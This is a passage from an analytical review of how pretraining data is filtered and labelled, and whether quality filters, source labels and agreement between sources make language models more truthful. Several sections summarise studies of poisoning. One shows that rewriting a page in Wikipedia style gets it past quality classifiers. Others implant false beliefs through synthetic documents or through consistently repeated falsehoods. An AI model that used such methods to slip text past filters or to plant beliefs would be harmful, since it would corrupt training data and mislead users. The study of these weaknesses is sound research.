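Human graders have worked from similar definitions. Parmar and colleagues had three people label each of 25,000 web pages as high, medium or low quality. High-quality text had to be "grammatically correct, well-written, coherent between sentences and paragraphs", free of boilerplate and useful. Low-quality text was ungrammatical, incoherent, mostly boilerplate, obscene or toxic. Under this definition, an article on a made-up eye disease would be high quality if it was well written and contained no jokes.

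DataComp-LM (DCLM), another widely used dataset from 2024, went back to filtering with a classifier trained on examples. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that the classifier learned from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that consists largely of AI-written text, and from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DCLM thus used Reddit votes to select examples of good explanation, and the classifier then looked for pages with similar wording, whereas WebText had used the votes to select the pages themselves.

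The next table sorts these filters by what their scores measure.

| Filter | What earns a page a place | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| WebText (GPT-2) | A link from a Reddit post with three upvotes | Popularity and, in effect, origin |
| GPT-3 | Wording like that of Wikipedia, books and WebText | Style and topic |
| C4 | Enough sentences, closing punctuation, no banned words | Surface style |
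| FineWeb-Edu | A high predicted grade for teaching value | Usefulness in schools, topic and style |
| NVIDIA's classifier | Good grammar, coherence and useful content | Style and usefulness |
| DCLM | Wording like that of AI-written answers and popular Reddit explanations | Style and, indirectly, usefulness |

Recent datasets mostly reuse or combine these methods. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier over DCLM's web text, keeping pages that scored above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. They also used it to filter AI-written textbooks, with lower thresholds. The developers of EngGPT2 added FineMath, a set of mathematical pages that a classifier had graded for clear logical reasoning and step-by-step solutions. These criteria are closer to correctness than a general grade for teaching value, although a clearly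 explained solution can still reach the wrong answer.

Developers have copied the approach in other languages. For an Arabic model, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes one classifier that separates high-quality from low-quality text and another trained on an AI model's grades for the educational value of 100,000 pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a language model's ratings of overall quality were inconsistent, explaining that "text quality" is "inherently ambiguous without further specification". The dataset's developers scored educational value, scientific and technical content, and toxicity instead.

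IBM's GneissWeb combines DCLM's classifier with a second one and with checks such as a readability formula. Of the 200,000 examples of good text used to train the second classifier, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and other texts written by a language model. DCLM's classifier also learned partly from AI-written text, so new AI-written pages will probably score well on both, whether or not their claims are true.

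### Do articles from reliable outlets score higher?

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a quality score agrees with human judgements, including judgements about accuracy. OpenAI had not released the GPT-3 filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Their version distinguished the reference collections from ordinary crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy.

The first test of the filter used articles from American high school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and other features. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, though each effect was small. Essays from an English test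 for foreign students gave a similar result. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but varied widely with the question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored nearly 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.

To test whether the filter detected accuracy, they used existing factuality ratings of news outlets to collect about 9,900 articles from highly rated outlets and 7,700 from poorly rated ones. If it did, articles from the highly rated outlets should have scored higher. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

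With this many articles, the p-value implies that the shares of the two groups that passed would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points at any threshold a developer might have chosen. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no difference.

One weakness of the test is that the ratings applied to outlets, and nobody checked the individual articles. An outlet with a poor rating can still print correct football results, and a highly rated one can make mistakes. The study therefore uses an article's source as a stand-in for its truth, the same substitution that a critic of quality filters might object to.

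Suppose that 95% of the articles from the higher-rated outlets were accurate, and 80% of those from the lower-rated ones. A filter that passed every accurate article and no others would then have shown a 15-point gap between the two groups' pass rates. The rebuilt filter showed a gap of at most 2 points, so either it was not tracking accuracy closely or the outlets differed far less in accuracy than their ratings suggest. The study cannot show how the filter would score a true and a false article from the same newspaper.

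These results are for a filter from 2020. Later filters learned from different examples and grades, so they need separate tests.

### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran such a test in May 2026. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, preserve all names and dates, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two released by NVIDIA.

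| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

For a developer, the number of documents that cross the threshold matters more than the average rise, which looks modest. According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of the documents and admit them. The body of the paper gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for the Nemotron version and just over 7% for the Mixtral version, counting documents that scored 2 or less before the rewriting and passed a threshold of 3 afterwards. Either figure for FineWeb-Edu is large, because the filter normally keeps only about 8% of the text it processes.

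One document was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version is headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and refers to the reviewer as "a user". The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which is still below 3. If the scores come from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, though, 2.76 would have been just enough for the first stage of IMU-1's training. The score for a classroom exercise on binary code, which was already a good lesson, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

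FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions give points for clear, coherent writing, so a tidier version of the same page deserves a somewhat higher grade, and the classifiers were not simply fooled. The language model also sometimes broke its rules, for instance by adding a sentence that recommends the binary exercise to teachers. The paper describes its exact numbers as approximate. But the facts stayed mostly the same while thousands of decisions changed, so the scores must depend heavily on something other than the facts.

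Part of the problem comes from the AI graders that the classifiers imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students grade each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and the students gave grades 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. The documents were drawn from those whose scores had changed most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

The paper raises the concern that someone with an agenda could use the same trick to get text past a filter. Rewriting a page costs very little, and the attacker would not need to buy expired domains or time a Wikipedia edit, as in the attacks Carlini and colleagues described.

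### Removing noise

Filtering improves models even though quality scores are a poor guide to whether text is true. In a paper that first appeared in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this is because the filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that they are much worse at finding the best text.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several collections of good examples. Stricter filtering usually raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The models also got better at predicting the good examples up to a point, but for most collections they got worse again as the filter became stricter. With two of the collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Most people in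 the field would attribute the higher ARC-Easy scores to the filtered text resembling the good examples, but in that case the models should also have become better at predicting those examples.

The invented crawl in the first table shows how this can happen. If a developer keeps only the top 1% of pages, all of them will be step-by-step explanations, because those have the highest ratio. A model trained on them will never see a forum answer, though forum answers make up 60% of the good examples. The filter selects pages that are unlike the rest of the web, and these may not be typical of the good examples.

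This can be an advantage. In one experiment, researchers used a filter to select 20% of the crawl, then used this very large collection as the examples of good text for a second filter. They ran the second filter on the crawl and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the large collection answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, and one trained on the top 1% answered 53.8%. Even a good collection contains some text that looks like ordinary web pages, and the second filter tended to leave such text out.

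They also proposed a test of whether a ranking measures quality. Cleaner text should be easier to learn from, so much so that a model trained on it predicts dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. Cleaner text mostly passed this test when they made text dirty by scrambling its word order, but rankings from a quality classifier did not pass. They concluded that these rankings are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

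Spam and pages of random keywords contain few true claims worth learning. Filtering them out probably raises the share of true claims in the remaining data, but it does not remove false claims on well-written pages.

### The builders' reply

People who build filters choose them because models trained on the filtered data do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They can fairly say that they never offered the filters as tests of truth. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that FineWeb-Edu beat every other open web dataset on several benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On one of them, MMLU, it needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match a rival dataset's final result. IBM's team tried many combinations of filters and chose the one with the best scores among those that kept at least 10 trillion tokens. In Parmar and colleagues' experiments, removing duplicates raised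 average accuracy from 57.2% to 58.9%, and quality filtering raised it to 59.5%.

These gains are also indirect evidence about truth. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects, and a filter that filled a training set with false chemistry would presumably lower the chemistry score. If scores rise, the filtered text probably contains more correct statements of the kind tested in exams.

Benchmark scores give limited evidence about whether a quality filter keeps out false claims. Exam questions cover well-known facts that many pages state correctly, so the scores won't show whether the filter let in false claims about a rare disease or a local politician. Some popular benchmarks hardly test facts. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Scores can also rise because the filter selects text on the subjects of the test. Nait Saada and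 colleagues tried different collections of good examples for the filter, and ARC-Easy itself produced the best results on ARC-Easy. To find out whether filtering changes which claims a model treats as true, researchers need to train models on filtered and unfiltered data and compare them.

### Where researchers infer accuracy from the source

In *Factuality of Large Language Models*, a survey of research on why models make false statements, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reasonably point out that misinformation in training data can lead to false answers. They say this motivates using high-quality text, and they turn to automated filters to find it. Their first example is the GPT-3 filter, which selects text by its resemblance to reference collections, but Gururangan and colleagues had found two years earlier that this kind of filter barely distinguished reliable news outlets from unreliable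 ones.

In the survey's second example, the developers of Meta's Llama models repeated documents from certain sources more often in training. Wang and colleagues describe this as up-sampling "the most reliable sources, thereby amplifying knowledge accuracy". This argument is better than the first because it depends on where the documents came from rather than how they read. It could be sound if somebody had measured how often each source was right on the subjects in question, but the survey gives no such measurement and only asserts that the sources are reliable.

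Parmar and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the type of page. They found that websites of organisations, products and individuals, along with news articles and blogs, made up more than 65% of the crawl. They suggest this may explain why recent models have so much world knowledge, since homepages "provide factual information on people, places, and items". Many homepages do, but by the study's own definition the subject of such a page is also its publisher, so a company that lies about its battery would do so on its homepage.

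### A filter that scores accuracy

At least one recent filter includes truth among its criteria. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single grade for educational value hides important differences, because a page can be engaging and wrong. It scores six properties separately, including factual accuracy, which it defines as "correctness, precision, internal consistency, and absence of unsupported claims".

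They started with text that FineWeb-Edu's filter had already accepted. For each property, they showed a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, pairs of excerpts of up to 512 tokens and had it choose the better one. They then trained a smaller model to give each excerpt a score *s*, such that the chance of the judge preferring excerpt *j* to excerpt *i* is

P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i)).

Two excerpts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an excerpt that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. After training, the small model can score a page without comparing it with anything. The team used it to score 322 million documents, which took about 72 hours on 32 powerful chips.

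Across the six properties, the small model agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of new pairs. That figure measures agreement with the judge, not with the facts. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the two excerpts and the criteria, so it had to rely on what it already knew and how the text read. Checking claims is difficult even with a search engine. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 results in which the best automatic checker, which used GPT-4 and Google, scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed false claims and false alarms. Newer models should do better, but a filter for trillions of tokens has to use a model that is cheap to run.

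A document's score is also the average over its excerpts, so one dangerous error in a long and otherwise accurate article would hardly lower it. Accuracy scores are a poor fit for fiction, which doesn't claim to be true. The accuracy scores of preschool materials fell into two clusters, and the researchers suspect that fairy tales account for the lower one.

The new scores correlated only weakly with FineWeb-Edu's grade. The strongest correlation among the six properties was 0.33, for suitability to secondary schools, so the correlation for accuracy, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, was no stronger. The correlations were weak partly because all the documents had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, and correlations shrink when the low grades are missing.

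Garrod and colleagues then trained small models on the filtered text. Their main version kept only documents above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, about 16% of the total. The model trained on it averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, against 38.1% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu text. By mistake, they had also made a version with a stricter threshold for structure and looser ones for engagement and accuracy, which let in documents from the 42nd percentile of accuracy upwards. The model trained on that version averaged 39.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. But a developer who chose between the two versions by benchmark scores, as developers normally do, would have picked the one with the lower accuracy threshold.

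## What models learn from source labels

Quality filters decide whether a document enters the training set. A developer can also tell the model where a document came from by putting a source label such as "en.wikipedia.org" at the top. People often judge a claim by its source, but a model trained with labels may not learn which sources are accurate, because training directly rewards predicting the next token, not accuracy.

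*Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling models with labels, gives a simple account of what a label adds. Suppose all the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. A model without labels has to guess the source *f* from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over the two possibilities:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, f) × P(f | text so far).

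Suppose that 98% of Wikipedia pages that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", but only 70% of Reddit posts do, with the rest naming Sydney or making a joke. Without a source label, a model that assigns the two sources equal probability gives "Canberra" a probability of 84%. With a label, the probability becomes 98% for Wikipedia or 70% for Reddit. Learning that Wikipedia is usually right and that Reddit users often write "Sydney" therefore improves the model's predictions.

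A source's statements can help a model predict other training text, be consistent with the rest of the data, and be true. These properties often occur together, but an experiment that demonstrates one does not demonstrate the others.

### Random tags with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that models can learn to treat sources differently. The researchers used tags of six random characters as sources, so that none had an existing reputation. Each tag introduced statements that linked a made-up alias to a famous person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra. The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. The researchers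 took a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters (weights), already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further in two stages.

In the first stage, the model was trained on statements that identified aliases as named people, each under one of two tags, and on separate documents containing questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the person named in statements under the first tag. If a statement identified xyz as Cleopatra, for example, the answer to a question about what xyz did would be "Queen". Answers about aliases under the second tag never fitted, so a statement might identify abc as Socrates while an answer placed abc in the UK. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the first tag's statements and ignoring the second's.

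In the second stage, the model saw only new statements about new aliases, with no questions, so nothing rewarded it for favouring either tag. When the researchers then asked it about the new aliases, its answers fitted the statements under the previously consistent tag more often than those under the inconsistent one. It had absorbed the consistently tagged statements better, even though it had learned to predict the wording of both sets equally well. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases.

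They also weakened the link between tag and consistency. When each tag was consistent half the time, the model treated the two alike, and it treated them more differently as the tags became more informative. When one tag was consistent for 95% of people and the other for 5%, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence. It absorbed the better tag's inconsistent statements more than the worse tag's consistent ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the first group and supported the second. A model can therefore absorb a source's occasional errors because the source is usually right, even when other documents refute them.

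One result does not fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the consistent tag. The second stage also included statements under a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases from this new tag than on those from the consistent one, which the researchers could not explain. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases from the consistent tag, as expected. On the direct question, the gap between the two familiar tags may therefore come more from the model discounting the inconsistent tag than from any special trust in the consistent one.

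The effect also depended on details unrelated to reliability. It mostly vanished when the person's name came before the alias in the statement, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. Similar results with other language models and an image classifier suggest that the effect isn't specific to Pythia.

It is not fully clear how the model does this. It might store each statement's source and look it up when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program to identify, from the model's internal activity, which tag had introduced an alias. The program could not do so with the standard word order, so the model was probably not looking up the source. The effect might instead come from the training updates. After the first stage, an update on a statement under the consistent tag also tended to push the answers to related questions in a matching direction,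 and an update on a statement under the other tag did so less. If this explanation is right, the label affects how strongly learning a claim changes the model's related answers, but the model may keep no accessible record of the claim's source.

In this experiment, a "reliable" source was one whose statements agreed with other training documents. The string "xyz" stood for Cleopatra only because the training data used it that way. Because of this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data such as conspiracy theories" could easily poison a model. They also note that they used only toy datasets.

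Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) found a similar effect in GPT-3, a much larger model (175 billion parameters). Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unlabelled descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model to recall what the remaining 20 did.

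| Share of unlabelled descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

Always going with the better source is sensible for someone who must give a single answer. But if that source is right 75% of the time, we would expect about a quarter of the answers to be wrong, and a user who saw only the answer would not know this. The test also covered only recall. Early attempts to have the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

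### How a false source can earn trust

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, controlled how much support each source received from the rest of the data. They wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them. The biographies began with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some people, newspapers in group A gave one set of details, such as birthplace and employer, and those in group B gave a conflicting set. Extra biographies that named no newspaper then backed one version or the other. For the remaining people, the training data contained only one biography from each group.

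The researchers tested which version the model assigned a higher probability for this last set of people. When the extra biographies had split evenly, the model favoured each group's version about half the time. When most of them had agreed with group A, the model favoured A's claims about people whom no other document mentioned, and the preference grew with the size of the majority. The same thing happened when the groups differed only in whether a single newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

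Because the people were fictional, neither version was true. To see what this kind of learning would do with a source that is always wrong, suppose that two newspapers report the birthplaces of 500 real residents of a town. The Harbour Post gets every birthplace wrong, and the Valley Record gets every one right. Ten other pages mention each resident, and nine of them repeat the Post's version.

| | Harbour Post | Valley Record |
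|---|---|---|
| Share of its claims that are true | 0% | 100% |
| Share of other pages that agree with it | 90% | 10% |
| Average cost of predicting the other pages by giving its version a 90% probability | 0.47 bits | 3.00 bits |

Training reduces the loss in the last row. For each word, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 90% and 3.32 bits for 10%. If the model gives 90% to the Post's version and 10% to the Record's, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. If it gives 90% to the Record's version instead, the average is 0.9 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 3.00 bits. Training will therefore push the model towards the Post's version.

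Suppose both papers write about a new resident, Ana, whom no other page mentions. The Post falsely says she was born in Lisbon, and the Record says Porto. If the model behaves like the one that Li and colleagues trained, it will favour Lisbon because other pages repeated the Post's earlier falsehoods, even though none repeated this one.

If the Post had instead been right about everyone and the Record wrong, the training documents could have been identical, and the same training would then have produced the same model. So no label could teach the model which paper to believe. The model would need evidence from outside these documents, such as birth certificates.

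Removing duplicates would not help if the nine pages were rewrites of the Post's reports. Looking for shared mistakes, as Dong and colleagues did, would also work poorly here, because their method starts by treating the majority's answers as correct.

The same mechanism may partly explain why models respond to style. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 conflicting details in different styles before training it on any extra biographies. It favoured newspaper style over the style of a novel in 63.9% of comparisons, and correct spelling over misspelling in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when they added plain biographies that supported the two styles equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. They suggest that models learn during their original training which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. They did not test this by training a model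 from scratch, and they caution that findings from invented biographies may not carry over to real data.

### When agreement is a sign of truth

A defender of this kind of learning could reply that agreement is usually good evidence, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If most web sources were independent, a model that relied on consistent sources would mostly be relying on accurate ones.

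In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch to test whether they would assign more probability to correct solutions without source labels. Each mathematical problem in the training data appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the total probability it gave to all possible solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, which fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

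Correct solutions thus had a modest advantage over scattered errors but none over errors that followed this one rule. When false solutions that followed a rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false version in 72% of pairs, and at four to one, in 90%. One false rule of a different design did somewhat less well against correct solutions, and Krestnikov could not establish why. The models are also tiny by current standards, and arithmetic is an unusually orderly subject. Still, a rumour that many sites copy, or a conspiracy theory whose parts support each other, is closer to the single false rule than to random error.

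Agreement between sources can also determine whether a model generalizes a source's reliability to a new subject. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. One agent, G, used the true meaning for three operators and never appeared with the fourth.

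In one version of the data, some of the other agents were truthful about all four operations and another was untruthful about all four. The model expected G to be truthful about the fourth operation as well. In another version, each of the other agents was right about some operations and wrong about others. The model expected G to be untruthful about the fourth, although G had the best record of the agents it was tested on. This seems to be because the agent most similar to G in the data had got that operation wrong.

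Many real sources are mixed in this way, like the company that lies about its battery. A model that learns from labels could overestimate or underestimate the reliability of such a source, depending on which other sources it resembles.

### Repeated facts and wasted capacity

Some of the interest in source labels comes from the separate question of how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this with invented biographies containing facts such as birth dates. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model had learned. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

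In one experiment, researchers mixed junk into the training data so that only one token in eight came from useful biographies. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact still appeared 100 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. The damage was smaller when the useful facts appeared more often, and with 1,000 exposures capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

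When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to 2-fold, or about 50 million bits in the example. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but it evidently learned that text after the token was worth storing. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can identify "high-quality data" by itself.

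"High-quality" is misleading here, because the useful biographies were no truer than the junk. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, usefulness in this experiment depended on how often documents about a subject appeared, not on whether they agreed with other data. This definition would class a false story repeated on thousands of pages as useful and an accurate page about an obscure village as junk. Labelling a site that keeps repeating the same rumours could therefore help a model store them.

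Later papers omit this distinction. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) summarises the result as showing the benefit of marking "high-credibility data", but the experiment did not involve credibility.

### Web addresses as labels

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on real web pages. Its method, MeCo, puts the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training, and the model has to predict only the document. The last 10% uses no labels, so that the model learns to work without them. This step matters because a model that saw labels throughout training scored 50.3 on average when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

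A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained with the full method on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7 across ten benchmarks. A model trained in the ordinary way needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by 33%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The model benefited from labels that showed which pages belonged together, even when the labels did not name a reputable publisher. To check whether the names mattered, the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", that stayed the same for every page from that site. The score was again 56.7. Short topic labels that another model had written, such as "Technology leader biography", worked nearly as well, at 56.6, though they reveal nothing about who published a page.

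The hashed labels do not rule out learned trust, because a model could still learn that pages under one random string are especially useful, as it did with the tags in the earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues offer this as one of two hypotheses that fit their results. The other is that labels help the model organise its training text without learning which groups are good.

Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing accuracy, because its questions are ones that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 with ordinary training to 38.5 with labels. But ordinary training on more data also raised it to 37.8, so most of the improvement may have little to do with sources.

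The researchers added an invented web address to each benchmark's questions, chosen to suit the subject, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a benchmark on elementary science. Across the ten benchmarks, these addresses raised the MeCo model's average score by 0.5 points and an ordinary model's by only 0.1.

Two real addresses made a larger difference on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when the model was given no worked examples. It answered 60.9% correctly after the address www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% after boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address, so the trivia site's address accounted for most of the 7.3-point gap.

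The model's weights were identical in all these tests, so the address changed only the sort of page the model was continuing, not what it had learned. On a trivia site, the next words after a question are usually the right answer, while on a forum they may be a joke. This effect is useful for steering a model, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned how accurate either site is. An invented site has no track record, so the words "fact" and "quiz" in its address were presumably enough to produce the effect. Anyone can register a similar name to make a site look factual.

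### Addresses, topics and quality scores

Two later studies from EPFL, a Swiss university, compared several kinds of label. Both trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that only full web addresses helped. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Neither FineWeb-Edu's quality score nor a label for the page's topic and format improved average performance.

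Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, suspected that these other labels were too coarse. The quality score had only three values because the dataset already excluded every page graded below 3. They replaced it with a two-digit score, and replaced the 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions from a language model. Both finer labels helped. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, with five worked examples before each question.

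| Label in front of each document | Average score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | Both |
| Full web address | 47.7 to 47.8 | Both |
| Domain only | 47.2 | *Beyond URLs* |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | Both |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | *Beyond URLs* |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | Both |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | *Beyond URLs* |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1 | *Beyond URLs* |
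| Full address and coarse quality score | 46.1 | *URLs Help, Topics Guide* |

A label seems to help mainly by dividing the pages into small, informative groups. Part of an address can even summarize the page that follows, as "/wiki/Metadata" does. If labels worked by marking which pages to trust, a quality score should have been among the best labels, and adding one to the address should have improved the result. Instead, the combination did worse than no label. With the finer score, it sped up learning at first, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels.

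Every document had the same five meaningless tokens, so the tokens contained no information about any particular document. Yet the model learned to use them differently for well-written and badly written text. It can therefore pick up some signs of quality, as FineWeb-Edu defines it, without a label.

The headline savings also overstate how secure the gains are. In the earlier of the two studies, training with addresses raised the average score by about one point when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. MeCo's method of dropping the labels near the end of training brought no improvement in that study. The researchers suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain this. Neither study's benchmarks test whether a model is less likely to accept a false claim from a source with a poor record.

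### Labels in newer models

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how models handle untrustworthy sources, described models trained with source labels as "small proofs of concept", but expected larger ones to learn relevant skills. Developers have since used labels in bigger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training document. They say the labels make the text that follows easier to predict, and do not present them as a way to make the model more truthful.

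Labels may help models answer correctly when the right answer depends on place. Two articles from different countries can give different voting ages and both be right, and a label lets the model learn both without treating them as a contradiction. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models trained on news articles labelled with their address, country and continent, alongside otherwise identical models trained without labels. The labels are meant to improve answers to local questions.

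However, a label in the text is easy to forge, and a model that infers the source from the wording can also be misled. *Steerable by Design* notes that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode". It proposes feeding the label in through a separate channel that the text cannot affect, which protects the label's authenticity.

Developers might instead state the warning in plain words. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail badly, because models trained on documents that made a false claim and also flagged it as false came to believe the claim. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres in 2024. Asked who would win a race between Sheeran and a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds, the models answered that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin". According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements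 even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, worked better but still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across six claims.

The random tags had the opposite result, in that a meaningless string changed how much the model absorbed. One likely reason is that the tags came with thousands of questions and answers that trained the model to treat them differently, while a warning placed beside a claim provides much less of that training. The kind of warning may matter too. In informal experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed its claims less when the text named a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny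 them.

Retraction notices are warnings of this kind. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect* on the same forum, one of the researchers described rough early tests in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. The researchers did not pursue this, partly because the model might also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

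The random-tag experiment suggests that developers who want a label to teach a model about accuracy could train the model on labelled documents together with questions whose answers people have checked independently. Agreement with the rest of the data would then mean agreement with checked facts, at least on the subjects the questions cover. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust similarly used a database of facts to set each website's starting accuracy.

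Models can learn to rely too much on accurate labels. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions with an annotation beside one of the options. The more often the annotation had marked the right answer in training, the more often the model chose the marked option afterwards. When the annotation was always right, a model could answer every training question correctly by following it, which may have been easier to learn than working out the answers. A model trained with very reliable source labels might likewise learn to depend on them, and do worse when a label is missing or attached to the wrong document.

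## What filtering does to model beliefs

Filtering or labeling data makes a model more truthful only if it changes which claims the model treats as true. Asking about a claim directly is a poor test of this, because a model may repeat a sentence from its training data without using that information in any task where it is relevant.

### Measuring a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how deeply a model believes something. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

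Some of their tests asked about the claim directly, while others set tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To see whether the belief held up under challenge, the researchers told the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood and told it to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

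The last kind of test uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied the probes to the implanted claim and to the fact it replaced.

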